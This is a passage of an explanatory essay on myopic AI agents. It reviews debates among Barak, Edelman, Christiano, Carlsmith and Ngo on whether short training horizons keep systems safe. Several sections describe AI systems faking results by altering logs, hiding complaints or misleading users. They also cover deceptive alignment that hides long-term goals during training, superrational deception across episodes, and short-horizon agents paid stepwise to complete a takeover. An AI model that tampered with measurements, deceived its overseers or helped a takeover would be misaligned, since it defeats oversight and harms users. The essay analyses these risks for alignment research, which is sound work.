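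The forecasting argument is stronger, but it applies only to outcomes nobody can predict. If the rewards after step h are equally uncertain whatever an agent does, they can't affect its choice, and an agent with a horizon of h loses nothing by ignoring them. Professional training brings fairly predictable benefits years later, so an agent with a short horizon loses by turning it down. It also loses by not saving money, which is useful in almost any future. The essay's argument still has some force here, because the people who hold the plan can follow a simple rule such as "save money" as well as a machine can.

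### A service built in twenty pieces

In the discussion, Barak described how a company might build an online service. Someone proposes a feature and names the measure it should improve, such as the time a page takes to load. Others write the code, test it, release it and evaluate the result. A different AI system, with its own objective, could do each job.

Suppose the service needs twenty features that take ten days each, and earns nothing until all of them work. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 that can earn 0.5 per day from routine work accepts setups of up to 68 days, so it refuses this 200-day setup. If the company instead pays for each feature on completion, no agent has to wait more than ten days to be paid, and only the company's managers need to care about earnings 200 days away.

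Dividing the work also lets reviewers catch mistakes early. Suppose each of a service's 20 features has a 10% chance of a fault that ruins the service. If the company tests only the finished product and starts over after each failure, the service works 12% of the time, and the company must build about 164 features on average to get a working one. If reviewers test each feature as soon as it is built, catch 90% of the faults and have those features redone, the service works 80% of the time, and the company builds about 22 features on average.

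Barak and Edelman made a similar point about training. If each step carries a 10% risk of a dead end, a system rewarded only after 20 steps earns the reward in 12% of its attempts. If the reward comes after 100 steps, the system earns it in about one attempt in 38,000. They expected this to favour short training objectives. Developers have since had more success in training language models over many steps, so the obstacle looks less serious than it did in 2022.

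A chain of short-horizon systems does worse when the value of one system's work becomes clear only at the end of the project. Suppose a company needs a foundation for its code before it can build 20 features. A quick foundation takes 10 days and each feature then takes 10 days, for a total of 210. A thorough one takes 30 days but cuts each feature to 6, for a total of 150. A reviewer who judges the foundation by whether it works and how soon it is ready prefers the quick one. The later systems then deliver each feature in 10 days, and every feature passes its tests. The project takes 60 days longer than it would have with the thorough foundation, but no review finds a fault because nobody sees how fast the work would have gone.

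A reader of the essay objected that good software engineers plan the structure of a program well ahead, and that long research programmes matter greatly in mathematics. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, but it wasn't obvious that the outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

The reviewer could still reward the thorough foundation by predicting that the service will need more than five features, the point at which the foundation starts to save time. That prediction is a long-run value estimate, with the errors such estimates bring. The chain therefore needs fewer of these estimates than non-myopic approval does, but it needs them at the steps that shape all later work.

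In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how far a chain might go when people can make these judgements. Someone wants to earn a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI system proposes a plan and then, as events unfold, one next step at a time. It cares only about the reward for its current proposal, so Carlsmith suggests thinking of it as a succession of distinct agents. If the person can recognise a good next step without being able to think of one, the system earns the most reward by proposing steps that lead to the billion. If the person can't recognise good steps, Carlsmith expects the system to propose plans that look good but fail, which he distinguishes from plans designed to give an AI control.

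Barak and Edelman were also optimistic about recognition, because checking a solution is usually easier than finding it. Undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, which took physicists centuries to arrive at. Barak and Edelman conceded that some strategies have no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous tree of possible replies can justify. People would have to follow such a strategy blindly, and they thought company boards would refuse to. They also thought the real world is too unpredictable for such strategies to be worth much.

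### Why the period of judgement grows

Christiano's main reply, *Mechanism 1*, was that developers may not be able to keep the judging period short. A company that uses AI to write its software can judge the code by reading it and asking the system to explain its decisions, or it can run the code and see how much computing it uses and what users report in the first hour. Running code is a very good way to find out whether it works, so companies that do it will tend to get better software.

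But rewarding results also rewards code that fakes them. A system that writes software could alter the logs, hide users' complaints or mislead the users, all within the hour. If the company later discovers the deception, for example because customers don't come back, it marks those cases as failures and trains on them. The system may then learn not to tamper with the measurements, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that the company will later catch. In the second case, the company has unintentionally produced a system with a longer horizon.

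In universal-agent terms, the company has extended the episode. Judging code after a month instead of an hour removes the reward for every cover-up that fails within the month, but a cover-up that lasts longer is still rewarded, and the agent now has a month to prepare one. Outcome-based approval brought back the hack in MONA's loan task for the same reason.

This can happen even if the company doesn't train on the failures, because discarding the systems it catches has a similar effect. Christiano imagined that 95% of systems have short-term goals and 5% have long-term ones. Suppose the short-term systems tamper carelessly, and in every round the company catches a fifth of them and replaces those with copies of the remaining systems. If it never catches the long-term systems, they make up 82% of the total after 20 rounds. Any honest systems would survive too, but the procedure doesn't distinguish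 them from careful tamperers.

Carlsmith describes a more direct pressure towards long horizons. People want results such as the highest possible profit in a year, so they will probably try to train systems that pursue them. Safety training adds to this pressure, because a developer wants a model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade.

### The essay's defenders

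Edelman answered that Christiano's scenario requires companies to ignore the problem it describes. Even a superhuman system would struggle to hide every trace of tampering, so some of the damage would be discovered. The company itself would also suffer much of the harm, as it does with dishonest employees or careless accounting, which companies already spend money to avoid.

Christiano agreed that tampering would hurt profits but worried about the remedy, because a little extra training can quickly stop any fault common enough to notice, whichever of the two lessons the system learns. Another participant compared this to overusing antibiotics, which treats each infection but creates a larger problem later. Edelman gives good reason to expect that companies will react, but the cheaper way to react lengthens the system's horizon instead of keeping it short.

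Barak proposed separating training from use. The system would resemble a consultant with thousands of years of experience. Its code's later performance would not affect its training, so it would have no stake in what happened after delivery. With each proposal, the system would promise a measurable gain, such as a faster page, which managers could check without understanding the code. Other systems, trained to find bugs, would test the work.

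Christiano liked this design, which he called a "minimal-trust machine", but he didn't know how far it would scale. He compared the managers to people with no knowledge of software who oversee the senior engineers building Amazon, when the engineers care only about looking good that day. The engineers propose tests and argue over the results, and the managers can't tell who is right. He thought such arrangements work in real firms because people build up trust in experts over long periods. A system with a one-day horizon has no reputation to protect, so the short horizon that prevents long-range schemes also removes this safeguard.

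His "wild" guess was a 40% chance of a serious tampering problem under current methods. He could accept a claim that the problem had a 75% chance of not arising, but not a 99% chance. Barak preferred not to assign probabilities. No experiment in the exchange settles the question. Much depends on how people use late discoveries. If they use them only to judge the next piece of work better, as BoMAI's operators would, the discoveries never enter the system's reward. If they use them to retrain systems or choose which ones to keep, they have already lengthened the judging period.

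### Myopic training and myopic planning

The discussion so far has assumed that the system's horizon matches the period over which people judge it. *Open Problems with Myopia* raises a separate objection, that a trained system may plan further ahead than the period its training rewards. Myopic training makes the reward for an action depend only on a short stretch of time, but myopic planning requires the system itself to give no weight to anything later.

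Barak and Edelman thought that training a system on a short-term objective would usually produce a system with short-term goals. A language model learns to predict one word at a time from text that people wrote. If it were instead maximizing its total score on text it generated itself, it could write "blah" over and over. The first few repetitions are very improbable, but after about ten of them the next one is almost certain. If the first ten lose 15 bits each and later ones lose nothing, while ordinary text loses 2 bits per word, repetition scores better for any text longer than 75 words. GPT-3, the model they discussed, didn't do this, because its training never rewarded accepting a loss now to make later words easier to predict. They concluded that a long-term goal will emerge consistently only if it is correlated with, or causally related to, the short-term objective.

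Christiano's second mechanism is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training to protect goals that it will pursue later. Few short-term goals give a system a reason to score well in training, but almost any long-term goal does, because a low score would lead training to change the goal. He estimated about a 25% chance that this becomes a serious problem and resists simple fixes. Edelman found the mechanism plausible but speculative. He pointed out that a deceptive system has to work out how to score well within each episode, while one with the intended short-term goal can learn this gradually over training.

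Long-term goals may also be simpler. "Collect as many as possible before midnight" adds a deadline to "collect as many as possible", and training may favour the simpler goal if both score equally well that day.

A third route is selection among whole systems. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses a test in which pressing a button gives a reward of 1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. Training on one episode at a time favours pressing. But over 30 episodes, a system that always presses collects −260 and one that never presses collects 0, so a developer who keeps the systems with the highest totals keeps the ones that don't press. David Krueger and colleagues found in experiments that adding this kind of selection as an outer loop around training sometimes produces such behaviour. Companies that choose suppliers by their track record apply the same kind of selection more slowly.

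Richard Ngo objects that good short-term feedback depends on long-term consequences. In an example that *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts from him, an agent plans to write a novel full of propaganda for AI. A supervisor who reads the novel may be persuaded to approve of it, and a supervisor who hasn't read it can't judge its effects. More generally, a supervisor who wants a competent agent has to predict where each action leads and how good the result will be. An agent that learns to earn this approval has to make the same predictions, and like an agent with a long-term reward, it will take useful intermediate steps such as gaining resources.

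The reply to Ngo is that small errors in approval do less damage than small errors in reward. Suppose a designer wants berries and rewards an agent for each one, but the sensor also counts red plastic balls. A capable agent with a long horizon builds a factory to make plastic balls. If a person approves each action instead, the agent may pick up a few balls by mistake, but the person sees the plan for the factory and rejects it.

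Approving actions one at a time works while the supervisor understands them. Ngo argued that the supervisor's errors aren't independent, since one flaw in judgement can affect every step of a plan. If the supervisor wrongly believes that some end state is good, each action leading there earns approval, and the series is as harmful as it would be under a faulty reward. His critic relied on a supervisor who is more capable than the agent, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Both accepted that myopic training may well produce systems that plan far ahead, so the critic's reply is a defence of the feedback, not evidence that the trained system is short-sighted.

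This all concerns trained systems. A universal agent optimises its stated horizon by definition, so the only things that matter are what its objective contains and whether its later episodes or other agents can carry out a long plan that the agent itself has no reason to pursue.

### Cooperation between episodes

The button also shows how an agent's episodes might cooperate. Suppose the agent in each episode cares only about that episode, but knows that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. If it refrains from pressing, it can infer that its predecessor refrained too, and it gets 0. If it presses, its predecessor presumably pressed too, and it gets 1 − 10 = −9, so it refrains. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls this superrationality, and warns that the same reasoning could lead a myopic agent to deceive for the benefit of its successors.

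AIXI and BoMAI compare actions after a given history, which already contains the predecessor's choice, so they don't reason this way. Pressing gives the agent −9 instead of −10 if the predecessor pressed, and 1 instead of 0 if the predecessor refrained, so it is better by 1 in both cases. The argument might apply to universal agents that predict their own actions as part of the world, like those that Meulemans and colleagues study, because such an agent can treat its choice as evidence about similar choices elsewhere.

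An agent that doesn't know which episode it is in may refrain from pressing for another reason. Suppose pressing gives −10 to every episode after the thousandth. An agent that thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being in one of those episodes expects to lose by pressing. A universal agent with a complete record of its history can count its steps, so it knows which episode it is in.

### Plans that belong to someone else

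Other agents can carry out a long plan much more easily, by rewarding a short-horizon system for each step. Suppose ordinary work earns a reward of 0.5 per step, and someone who wants the 50-step takeover from the first section offers 0.6 for each step towards it. An agent with a horizon of one step accepts every time and completes the takeover, although it gives no weight to the result. The same arrangement produced the twenty features. In BoMAI's room only the operator can make such an offer, but a system connected to the internet could receive one from anyone, including an AI system with a longer horizon.

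Carlsmith accepts that a powerful short-term system can fairly easily become part of a dangerous long-term one. A simple program could repeatedly prompt it for the next step towards some distant goal and carry that step out. He still considers short-term systems a good deal safer than systems with long-term goals of their own, since in this setup the danger comes from whoever writes the program and chooses the goal.
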